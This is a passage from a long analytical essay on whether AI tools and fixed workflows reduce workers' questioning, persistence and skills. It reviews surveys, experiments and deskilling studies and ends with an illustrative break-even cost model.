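AI could plausibly lead people to ask more questions by lowering the cost of asking. A question is worth asking if its expected value exceeds that cost. Suppose the cancellations analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that the jump in price complaints has a cause worth $2,000 to uncover, which makes her question worth $40. She sensibly drops it if she has to spend an hour of her time, at $60, writing to the data team and chasing a reply, but she asks it if she can spend $2 of her time using a chatbot with access to the billing records.

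Exploratory questions are often unlikely to lead to anything useful. Making answers easier to get should therefore encourage exploratory questions more than routine ones, which people would have asked anyway.

Asking questions at work can be embarrassing. In a survey of 1,925 US workers, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 44% thought asking too many questions at work made them look incompetent. Among Gen Z workers, 42% had stayed silent because they had already asked too many. A worker can ask a chatbot a basic question without a colleague hearing it.

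Desvaux and colleagues describe a theory of curiosity, proposed by Erdemli and colleagues, that supports the same argument. Under this theory, a knowledge gap makes people curious if it seems relevant and they think they can manage it. If the gap matters but they doubt they can cope with it, they become anxious and avoid the information. An analyst who has never understood the billing tables might avoid them for years, then look into them once a chatbot can explain the columns. Desvaux and colleagues add that the theory needs further validation.

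The argument is strong for someone who already has a question, but like the information-gap account of curiosity, it explains less about where the question comes from. AI makes narrow questions easier to ask too, so the analyst might ask it forty questions about the discount email. The argument also applies best to an open conversation with an LLM, since a scheduled workflow that delivers a finished report every month may give her nowhere to type a question.

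### Counting websites and counting questions

Browsing records offer some support for the optimistic view. In *Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative US panel from 2019 to 2024 and relied on differences in when people took up LLMs. After taking one up, people visited more distinct websites each week, and the increase lasted. They also used search engines more, but only briefly.

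Gholami and colleagues had more detailed records for 308 users of the Chrome browser. They divided each person's browsing into sessions that ended after 30 minutes of inactivity. LLM users visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions that combined an LLM with a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with search alone, and about six in sessions with an LLM alone.

Optimists and critics can both find some support in these figures, but neither can conclude much about cause. A person planning a house move will probably use every tool available and visit many sites, while a person who wants one sentence translated needs only the LLM. Even the lasting increase after people took up an LLM could reflect a new job or project that led them to use both the LLM and new websites. The number of websites visited is also a poor measure of how many questions a person has, since someone comparing kettle prices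 might visit ten sites to answer one question.

Researchers who count questions have to track them across the places people ask them. Gholami and colleagues cite studies that found a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions for each other, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This does not necessarily mean programmers became less curious, since many probably asked a chatbot instead. Counting only chatbot messages could overstate growth in questioning, because programmers would once have asked a colleague some of those questions.

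A useful count would cover all these channels and separate exploratory questions from the rest. Anthropic's AI fluency index partly does this. In it, users were slightly less likely to identify missing context when Claude produced a document, which supports the critics. But the index covers only people using Claude, so it can't show what they would have asked without it.

### Learning from summaries

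People who learn from a summary may also end up with less to ask about. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, with 10,462 participants. Some participants learned about a topic from an LLM's summaries and others through web search. Melumad and Yun expected the LLM users to learn less deeply, because web searchers have to find sources and piece them together themselves, and the results supported this. The theory predicts shallower knowledge even when the core facts are the same.

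Participants then used what they had learned to write advice, for example to a friend. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on LLM searches less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it (infoDOCKET, 2025). Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* adds that the people who searched the web cared more about what they learned.

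Learning from an LLM instead of a web search could affect questioning in two ways. A person needs some knowledge of a subject to notice that something is odd. For example, an analyst who knows that a subscription costs $50 can spot the discrepancy when a customer complains about paying $100. Choosing which link to open next is also a small act of inquiry, because the searcher has to decide what she still needs to know. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, describes the appeal of an LLM as "Ask a question, get a polished synthesis and move on", and a user who moves on doesn't ask a follow-up question.

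But these experiments measured what people knew, how they felt about it and the advice they wrote, so the link to later questions is an inference. PsyPost points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a real stake might behave differently. The early experiments also used hypothetical situations, although the result held in later ones on topics that mattered to the participants personally. At work, the alternative to an LLM's summary is sometimes no research at all, and then even shallow knowledge could prompt a question the worker would not otherwise have had.

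### What workers report

SurveyMonkey's survey, reported in *State of Curiosity*, is the most direct attempt to measure curiosity at work. It found that 33% of directors and vice-presidents frequently use AI instead of asking a colleague a question, compared with 12% of individual contributors (employees without a management role). SurveyMonkey calls this the "AI middleman" and lists it among three forces that drain curiosity.

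However, the survey did not establish that directors had become less curious, since a director who asks AI instead of a colleague is still asking a question. The figures only describe where directors take their questions. A firm might still lose something when directors ask a chatbot, because a colleague might have told them they were asking about the wrong thing, and a junior employee might have learned from the exchange.

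SurveyMonkey also reports that workers who frequently use AI in place of a colleague are more likely to have redone work or missed an opportunity. It concludes that AI makes work "quicker to begin and slower to finish". People with complicated projects probably consult AI more and have more go wrong, so the pattern could arise even if AI saved everyone time. The respondents came from SurveyMonkey's own online survey panel. The company sells software for surveying employees and customers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading employers that they ask too few questions.

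Other company surveys are more positive. SurveyMonkey's (2026) third-quarter survey with the broadcaster CNBC found that AI users felt more productive and confident. SurveyMonkey saw "no signs of overreliance", though one in four had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of 20,000 workers by a company that sells AI tools, presents human agency as expanding while AI takes on more of the execution. A single round of self-reports can't show whether relying on AI changed workers' curiosity.

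### Boredom after working with AI

Experiments provide better evidence on whether unaided work feels duller after AI help. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues ran four, with more than 3,500 participants. Braun (2025) explains in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did a second alone, while others did both alone. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review for a subordinate.

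In *Research*, an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that ChatGPT improved people's work. Performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a different task without ChatGPT, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. People who never used ChatGPT stayed at about the same level throughout.

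Those percentages describe a change between two tasks, which could have different explanations. Suppose people rate their motivation at 5.00 out of 7 on a task with ChatGPT and 4.45 on the next task without it, a fall of 11%. If people who work alone rate both tasks at 4.45, ChatGPT raised motivation on the first task without lowering it on the second. If people who work alone rate both tasks at 5.00, ChatGPT left its users less motivated on the second task than they would otherwise have been, as critics fear.

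The researchers attribute the loss of motivation to AI taking over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and making people feel less in control. But people's sense of control returned when they went back to working alone. If a lack of control were the whole explanation, their motivation should have recovered too.

The effect might also come from receiving help of any kind. A manager whose human assistant writes most of a performance review might feel unmotivated when she has to write the next thing herself. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, the registration of a planned experiment, describes a relevant comparison. The experiment randomly assigns people to design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another participant, then measures their intrinsic motivation.

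Research on students looks more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate LLM use with moderate gains in motivation and learner autonomy, although one of them found smaller and more fragile effects on autonomy and agency. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which AI-assisted teaching motivated students more than conventional teaching did. Much of this evidence is self-reported by students. *Generative AI and student motivation*, a systematic review, found that most studies relied on questionnaires.

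These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Suqing Wu and colleagues, because a student can enjoy a course more when AI helps her with it and then enjoy an exercise without AI less. The worker's role probably also matters. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people may be less satisfied, and produce worse work, if they are passive in the early creative stages, and that stronger writers may suffer more. An analyst who receives June's report already written is in that passive position. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, suggests that AI supports innovation when workers can decide how to use it, but that they may merely comply with its outputs when employers build it into rigid workflows.

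Boredom doesn't reliably predict how many questions someone will ask. A bored analyst may approve a report without asking any, or she may explore the billing records because they interest her more.

### Giving up on unaided work

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people give up sooner after using AI, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each experiment, one group had an AI assistant for all but the last three of a series of problems, while a control group worked without AI throughout.

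The first experiment gave 354 participants 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the sidebar without warning, although participants knew from the start that they would have AI for only some of the problems. Everyone could skip a problem by pressing a button, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right.

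Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that standard by copying. This rule and an attention check excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group may therefore have kept fewer people who struggled with fractions.

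The second experiment had 667 participants. Before the AI appeared, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fractions and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it at the same point as the AI, so that both groups saw the screen change. The third experiment, with 201 participants, replaced fractions with reading comprehension. Participants read pairs of short texts and answered a multiple-choice question about each pair. The researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

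The table shows what people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, but the evidence that they gave up more often is weaker. In the second experiment, which was the largest and corrected the flaw, the gap in skipping was three percentage points, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.24). The gap in the reading experiment was statistically significant and remained so when the researchers excluded the two lowest scorers in the AI group. But the AI group skipped only about 20 of 255 questions in that experiment, compared with two or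 three of 249 in the other group.

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The researchers suggest that differences in use may explain why the average gap in skipping was so small.

| Use of AI in the second experiment | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
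| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who had asked for direct answers solved fewer problems and skipped more than the control group, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues caution that the way they used it may not have caused these differences. They suggest testing whether a "Socratic" AI, which would guide users instead of giving answers, could avoid the harm.

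The results for people who ignored the AI support that caution. They worked without help, much as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Some of that gap may be chance, since there were only 37 of them, but they were probably also more motivated or better at fractions. The groups had looked similar at the start, but three easy problems can't show much about how people differ. Those who copied answers may have cared less about fractions from the beginning.

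Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. If a tool completes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working without it feels like more effort than before. People who rarely struggle through problems may also never find out what they can do. Under the theory Desvaux and colleagues describe, these people would be more likely to avoid gaps in their knowledge, because they would doubt that they could close them.

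Lack of practice could be a simpler explanation for much of the result. By the time the AI group lost access to the AI in the second experiment, the control group had worked on 11 fraction problems unaided, and one of the three final problems was identical to one of those 11. Many people in the AI group had copied the AI's answers, so they would be expected to solve fewer of the final problems even if they were just as motivated.

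Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people who don't know how to divide fractions have less reason to try, however motivated they are. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated task, without AI or practice, would help separate the two explanations. If that group skipped as often as the AI group, the AI group's skipping would probably be due to the lack of practice.

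The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or fades with daily use.

### From fractions to questions at work

Persistence on fraction problems is only indirect evidence about curiosity at work. Liu and colleagues gave participants what Getzels called a presented problem, one where someone else has already set the question. The experiments measured whether people kept trying to answer that question, but could not measure whether they would ask a different one, because no question about the fractions could have changed the task.

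Persistence can hinder inquiry. An analyst who sorts all 400 of June's messages into six reasons may be less likely to find the billing fault than a colleague who gets frustrated after fifty and checks the bills. In the water-jar experiments, the students who had practised most kept using the long method when they should have abandoned it.

People also have different reasons to make an effort at work than in the experiment. The participants had no stake in the fraction problems and received about $3 whether or not they tried. The analyst may care about her customers or her reputation, or be curious why complaints doubled, and any of these could keep her working when she would have skipped a fraction problem.

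Still, solving a hard fraction problem and following up an unexpected figure both require effort before any reward, and the effort may produce nothing. If quick answers make slow work feel more burdensome in general, as Liu and colleagues suggest and Monosov's theory would predict, they could discourage people from spending an afternoon in the billing records as well as from working on fractions.

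An employer will seldom take the AI away as abruptly as the researchers did, but a predetermined workflow can leave the analyst without help when she needs to ask something new, because it covers only the six reasons. When she wonders why complaints doubled, she is in a similar position to the participants who had just lost their sidebar. Unlike them, she may be free to ask a chatbot, in which case the ease of getting an answer helps her.

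Researchers could adapt the test with a planted billing fault to her situation. One group would first process several ordinary monthly reports with an AI workflow, and another would do so without one. Everyone would then receive the June figures and the billing data, with no workflow. Half of each group could also have a chatbot for this part, to show whether easy access to answers makes up for any loss of persistence. A second session a week later would show whether any loss lasts.

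## Deskilling: whether unused abilities are lost

The fourth premise of the argument against predetermined workflows is that asking fewer questions weakens people's later wish or ability to ask them. Wish and ability are separate, since an analyst may be curious about June's complaints and willing to spend an afternoon on them but not know how to investigate them. The evidence about ability comes mostly from deskilling research on accountants, doctors, programmers, school students and customer support agents.

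### A job, a worker and a beginner

"Deskilling" can mean that a job comes to require less skill. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the political economist Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A joiner once decided how to make a chair and then made it. Now an office works out the steps and cheaper, less skilled workers carry them out, which lowers costs and gives managers more control. The cancellations workflow fits this description closely. Its builder chose the six reasons and the analyst only applies them, so her job now takes less skill, even if she is as capable as ever.

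*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes a similar change in freelance work, in which clients produce a first draft with AI and pay a freelancer less to correct it than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through this earlier, when their job shifted from translating to repairing machine translations. Repairing a fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch, so the lower pay doesn't prove that the new job is easier. This position paper draws on an unfinished interview study, so it doesn't establish how common the change is.

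Deskilling can also happen to individuals. An experienced analyst might forget how to query the billing records after years of not doing it, and a new hire who starts with the workflow might never learn how. The new hire's problem is harder to notice because she has no earlier performance to compare with. It may also be harder to fix because she would have to learn the skill from scratch.

### Bainbridge's argument about exceptions

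The classic argument that automation causes this kind of loss comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automatic control systems, for example in industrial plants. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill and a good understanding of the process. But people keep a skill by using it, and they come to understand a process largely by controlling it and seeing what happens. Automation removes that daily practice, so the operator has less experience than before but still has to handle the hardest cases.

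Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant could draw on skills from their years of running it by hand, but their successors would not have those skills. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

A workflow that is right eleven months out of twelve gives the analyst little practice at handling the month when it is wrong. She has to notice the problem herself, whereas a plant operator usually has an alarm. But she has days to respond, compared with the operator's minutes, and can ask a colleague or a chatbot for help, so a rusty skill might be good enough.

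Bainbridge's argument depends on everyday work exercising the skill needed in exceptional cases. Running a plant by hand probably does so, but it is less clear that sorting 400 messages by hand teaches anyone to question the categories.

### The accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of skill loss in an office. It examines an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over time. The country's accounting and tax rules often give different figures for this loss. For example, a client might write off €10,000 of a €100,000 machine in its accounts in the first year, but €25,000 for tax. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference, and if nobody does so for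 several years, the mismatch becomes large and hard to trace.

In 2008, the firm adopted software that did this work automatically and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. Seven years later, managers replaced it with a general accounting system without this function. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old software. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and some months later clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences, because the old software had always done it and the accountants hadn't known they needed to. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures.

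Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened as a feedback loop:

1. Fixed asset accounting is slow and difficult by hand, so the accountants rely on the software.
2. The software makes very few mistakes. The work gets easier and the tax agency has fewer queries.
3. The accountants see nothing to worry about and become complacent.
4. They stop following what the software does, stop keeping up with tax law, and stop checking reports before they send them.
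5. Their skills fade or never develop.
6. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder than it was at the start, so they depend on the software more.

The managers were caught in a similar loop. Efficiency had gone up with no visible harm, so they saw no reason to insist on training. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and merely encouraged the others to attend outside courses. That accountant left soon after the firm dropped the software.

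The software could display the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew an explanation was there if they needed one. Explanations added to AI tools as a safeguard could have the same effect.

Of all the studies of deskilling, this one comes closest to showing that people can lose the knowledge they need to ask questions, as well as their techniques. An accountant who doesn't know about the yearly difference can't ask whether anyone has recorded it. Similarly, auditors with more helpful software could name fewer of their clients' risks. When the head of the department asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

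However, the evidence consists mostly of people's memories. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced losing the skill first-hand, and nobody had tested the accountants before the firm installed the software. Two of the accountants joined the department at about the time of the installation and had never known the work as deeply as a colleague with 15 years at the firm, so their problem was partly that they had never learned the skill. The software also followed fixed rules, unlike an LLM.

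The accountants did recover. The firm made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving, although the team leader remembered the transition as "excruciating".

The firm may not have made a mistake by letting the skill fade. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that people can safely lose skills that technology has made obsolete, such as changing gear by hand when a car has an automatic gearbox. If the managers had kept the software, the accountants might never have needed to do the work by hand. But the accountants remained legally responsible for their clients' reports, and for seven years they submitted reports they were increasingly unable to check.

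### Endoscopists on days without AI

A much-cited study of Polish doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), seems to show skill fading within months. It examined how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the same doctors worked with the system on some days and without it on others.

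The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

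But Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies, with or without AI, in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

The results from days with AI make this explanation more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also lower than the 28.4% before they had any AI, although that gap could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had declined, and that earlier trials may therefore have overstated how much AI helps. A change in patients would also lower the rate both with and without AI. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen when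 rates return to normal after a few unusually good months.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues propose that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. These are problems of effort more than skill, and a doctor could correct them right away by looking more carefully. Data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, when most of the searching happens, would help distinguish reduced effort from lost skill, but the researchers had none.

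Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) overstates the study's finding by presenting it as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says in the same article that the finding needs confirmation. There is also some evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the result of a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal".

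### Programmers learning a new library

The Polish doctors already had the skill being studied. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a new one. They ran the experiment through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

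The people with the AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged roughly 50% on the 27-point quiz, 4.15 points lower than the people without AI, who averaged roughly 65% (67% in Anthropic's own summary). The standardised effect was 0.74, so if scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI scored above the AI group's average.

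The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned a lot by fixing these errors. This is Bainbridge's argument on a small scale, because the assistant removed the small failures that would have prepared people for larger ones.

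Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and identified six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
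| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but the groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The same problem arose with people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment. Anthropic also says this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause.

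The experiment measured what participants knew minutes after an hour-long session, and none of them needed Trio for their jobs. Current models are also much better than GPT-4o at finding errors, so a programmer may need less of this skill than she used to, unless she has to judge whether the model has fixed the right thing.

Other research on programmers suggests the result depends on what AI replaces. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that LLMs helped open-source developers acquire skills, mainly in programming languages that are complex, poorly documented or changing fast. The benefit was not significant where developers had good documentation and active online communities. Shen and Tamkin's participants had clear instructions and worked examples, so they had less to learn from the assistant.

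Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants in two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, doesn't enforce any limit on AI. The results fit the idea that the competitions' qualifying rounds let in people who use AI to support their practice and keep out people who use it to avoid practice. Both kinds of user can produce the same work on Codeforces, and an employer who sees only finished work would also have difficulty telling them apart.

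### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The design of the tool can also affect how much people practise. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised as usual, some used a chatbot that would give them answers, and others used an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem themselves. All later took an exam without AI.

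| Group | Score in practice, compared with ordinary practice | Score in the exam, compared with ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative, so a student who would have scored 60 in the exam after ordinary practice would score about 50 after using the open chatbot.

Of the two groups that practiced with AI tools, one learned less than students with no AI, and the other learned about the same amount. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were a great success. Employers are usually in a similar position, because they see the work that people produce with AI and seldom have a reason to test them without it.

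The guided tutor prevented the harm, which is good evidence that AI help doesn't have to reduce learning. It is weaker evidence that tutors improve learning, because the students who used it did more than twice as well in practice but showed no detectable gain in the exam. The experiment also used an early generation of AI and specific kinds of mathematics problem. Like the programmers, these students were still learning, so the lower exam scores reflect skills they failed to gain rather than skills they lost.

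### Support agents during outages

The best counter-evidence is a workplace study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), which Tsipursky also reports. It covered 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

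When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, their performance should have returned to its earlier level. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best performers. This evidence comes from one kind of work at one firm, and outages are a less reliable test than an experiment that removes the tool from randomly chosen agents. Still, the agents were doing their real jobs, unlike the programmers and students.

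Surprisingly, suggested replies taught people something, even though they resemble the shortcut that harmed the mathematics students. Tsipursky suggests that the difference is how people use the help. An agent can revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacts and apply what she learns to the next conversation. A student who copies a solution skips the exercise and gets no such feedback. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the feedback while keeping the rest of the task the same.

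A second possible reason is that a good reply demonstrates the skill. If an angry customer writes in and the assistant suggests apologising, restating the problem and then asking for the order number, the agent can read that reply and do the same next time. The answer to a fraction problem shows much less of the method, so a student can copy "5/6" repeatedly without learning how to get it.

If this is right, people could learn some skills from a predetermined workflow and not others. The cancellations workflow drafts a polite offer to every customer, so the analyst might get better at writing offers. But the finished report doesn't show her how someone chose the six reasons, what they left out, or when the list stops being suitable. Like the student who copies "5/6", she sees the answer to a framing problem without the work that led to it.

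The study of support agents had a similar limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how fast agents resolved the issues customers brought to them. An agent could become very good at calming customers who had paid twice, and resolve more of their complaints per hour, without asking why so many people had paid twice that week.

### Whether people lose the skill of framing

*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives, half of whom said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. The executives rated understanding and framing problems as the skill that matters most to performance and as one of the five most at risk from AI. Judgement and decision making had the highest risk score.

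These are the opinions of a small group of executives, who didn't test anyone's ability to frame a problem. The firm that surveyed them sells advice on how to organise work around AI. Their answers only partly support critics of AI workflows, because the executives considered curiosity relatively safe. At the start of their article, Goel and colleagues list curiosity among the things AI erodes, but a page later they list it among the protected skills.

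Actual measurements of framing over time are almost entirely missing. The main studies followed other abilities:

| Study | Ability measured | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Carrying out a known procedure, as they remembered it | Seven years with the software |
| Endoscopists | Finding adenomas | About three months on each side |
| Programmers | Understanding code and finding errors in it | About an hour |
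| Mathematics students | Solving set problems | Practice sessions, then an exam |
| Support agents | Resolving customers' issues | During outages |

In every case, someone else had decided what the problem was. The closest thing to evidence about framing is self-reports. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software engineers about their work with and without AI. They gave lower ratings with AI to many activities that surround coding, including how often they read documentation. One activity the paper discusses is breaking a large problem into smaller parts before writing any code. This is close to framing, but an engineer can divide a problem without asking whether it is the right one. Doing something less often also doesn't prove that a person has become worse at it.

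The gap exists partly because deskilling has attracted little attention in technical AI research. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about deskilling. The data that companies collect don't fill the gap either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

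There is no direct evidence that workflows weaken framing, so the case depends on whether ordinary work builds the skill. It plausibly does so indirectly, by giving people much of the knowledge they need to notice that something is odd. The accountants had mastered depreciation by working through cases, and those who stopped didn't notice that a whole step was missing. An analyst who has read thousands of cancellation messages will have a feel for how customers normally complain about price, so "you charged me twice" will sound different to her. If the workflow reads the messages for her, she may never develop this feel.

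The counter-argument is that routine work can also dull people, as it did the students who practised the water-jar method forty times. Someone who has sorted messages by hand into the same six reasons for five years might be especially unlikely to suggest a seventh. If AI takes over the sorting and her employer asks her to decide what the company should find out from the messages, she will practise framing questions far more than she did before. But that depends on the employer giving her the decision, which under Braverman's division of labour goes to whoever builds the workflow.

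The builder may therefore keep practicing, while the analysts who run the workflow never start. This might not be a problem for a firm as long as the builder stays. The accounting firm had also concentrated its knowledge in one person, and when that person left, it found out how little the others knew.

Researchers could test this directly. A large employer could choose by lottery which new analysts build and revise their own workflows and which only run other people's. It could then give all the analysts the same unfamiliar, misframed case after one year and again after two. The lottery would be essential because managers probably assign workflow building to people who already ask more questions.

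## What unasked questions cost, and whether AI can ask them

Even if workflows weaken people's ability to frame problems, an employer might reasonably accept the loss, because questions take time and most lead nowhere. The argument's fifth premise is that the lost questions are worth more than the workflow saves, and that nothing else supplies them. Their worth depends on a few quantities that an employer could in principle estimate. Whether anything else supplies them increasingly depends on whether AI can ask them.

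### A break-even rule

Suppose the subscription company also has business customers, 1,000 of whom cancel each year. It can run every cancellation through the workflow, or it can pay an analyst to investigate each one, reading the customer's messages and bills before deciding what the problem is. This open inquiry costs C more per case but finds a larger share of the misframed cases, and D is the difference between the two shares. Each uncaught misframed case costs the company L, because it loses a customer who would have stayed with the right help.

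The earlier condition for a net loss also gives a break-even share of misframed cases, m. Open inquiry pays when

m > C / (D × L)

Suppose open inquiry costs $45 more per case than the workflow and finds 60% of misframed cases, while the workflow finds 10%. Each missed case costs $5,000. The difference in detection rates, D, is 0.5, so the threshold is 45 / (0.5 × 5,000), or 1.8%. If 3% of 1,000 cases are misframed, open inquiry costs an extra $45,000 and catches 15 more of the 30, which saves $75,000. If only 1% are misframed, it still costs an extra $45,000 but catches only five more, which saves $25,000, so the company should stay with the workflow.

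AI could move the threshold in either direction.

| Situation | C | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $45 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| AI raises the workflow's detection rate to 50% | $45 | 0.1 | 9% |
| AI cuts the extra cost of open inquiry to $9 | $9 | 0.5 | 0.36% |
| Both | $9 | 0.1 | 1.8% |

A better workflow leaves fewer misframed cases for the analyst to find, so the time she spends looking for them is worth less. A chatbot that helps her search the bills reduces the work her inquiry takes, which makes it more worthwhile. With these numbers, the two effects happen to cancel out.

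All of the figures are invented, and the share of misframed cases is the hardest to measure. A company that runs only the workflow sees only the misframed cases that the workflow catches. If the true share is 3% and the workflow catches three of the 30 misframed cases, the company would estimate the share at 0.3% and wrongly conclude that open inquiry isn't worth its cost.

A trial might not settle the matter either. If the company investigated 200 random cases openly, at an extra cost of $9,000, it could expect to find three or four misframed cases if the true share were 3%, and about two if it were at the break-even level. These numbers are so close that chance could easily produce either one at either share.

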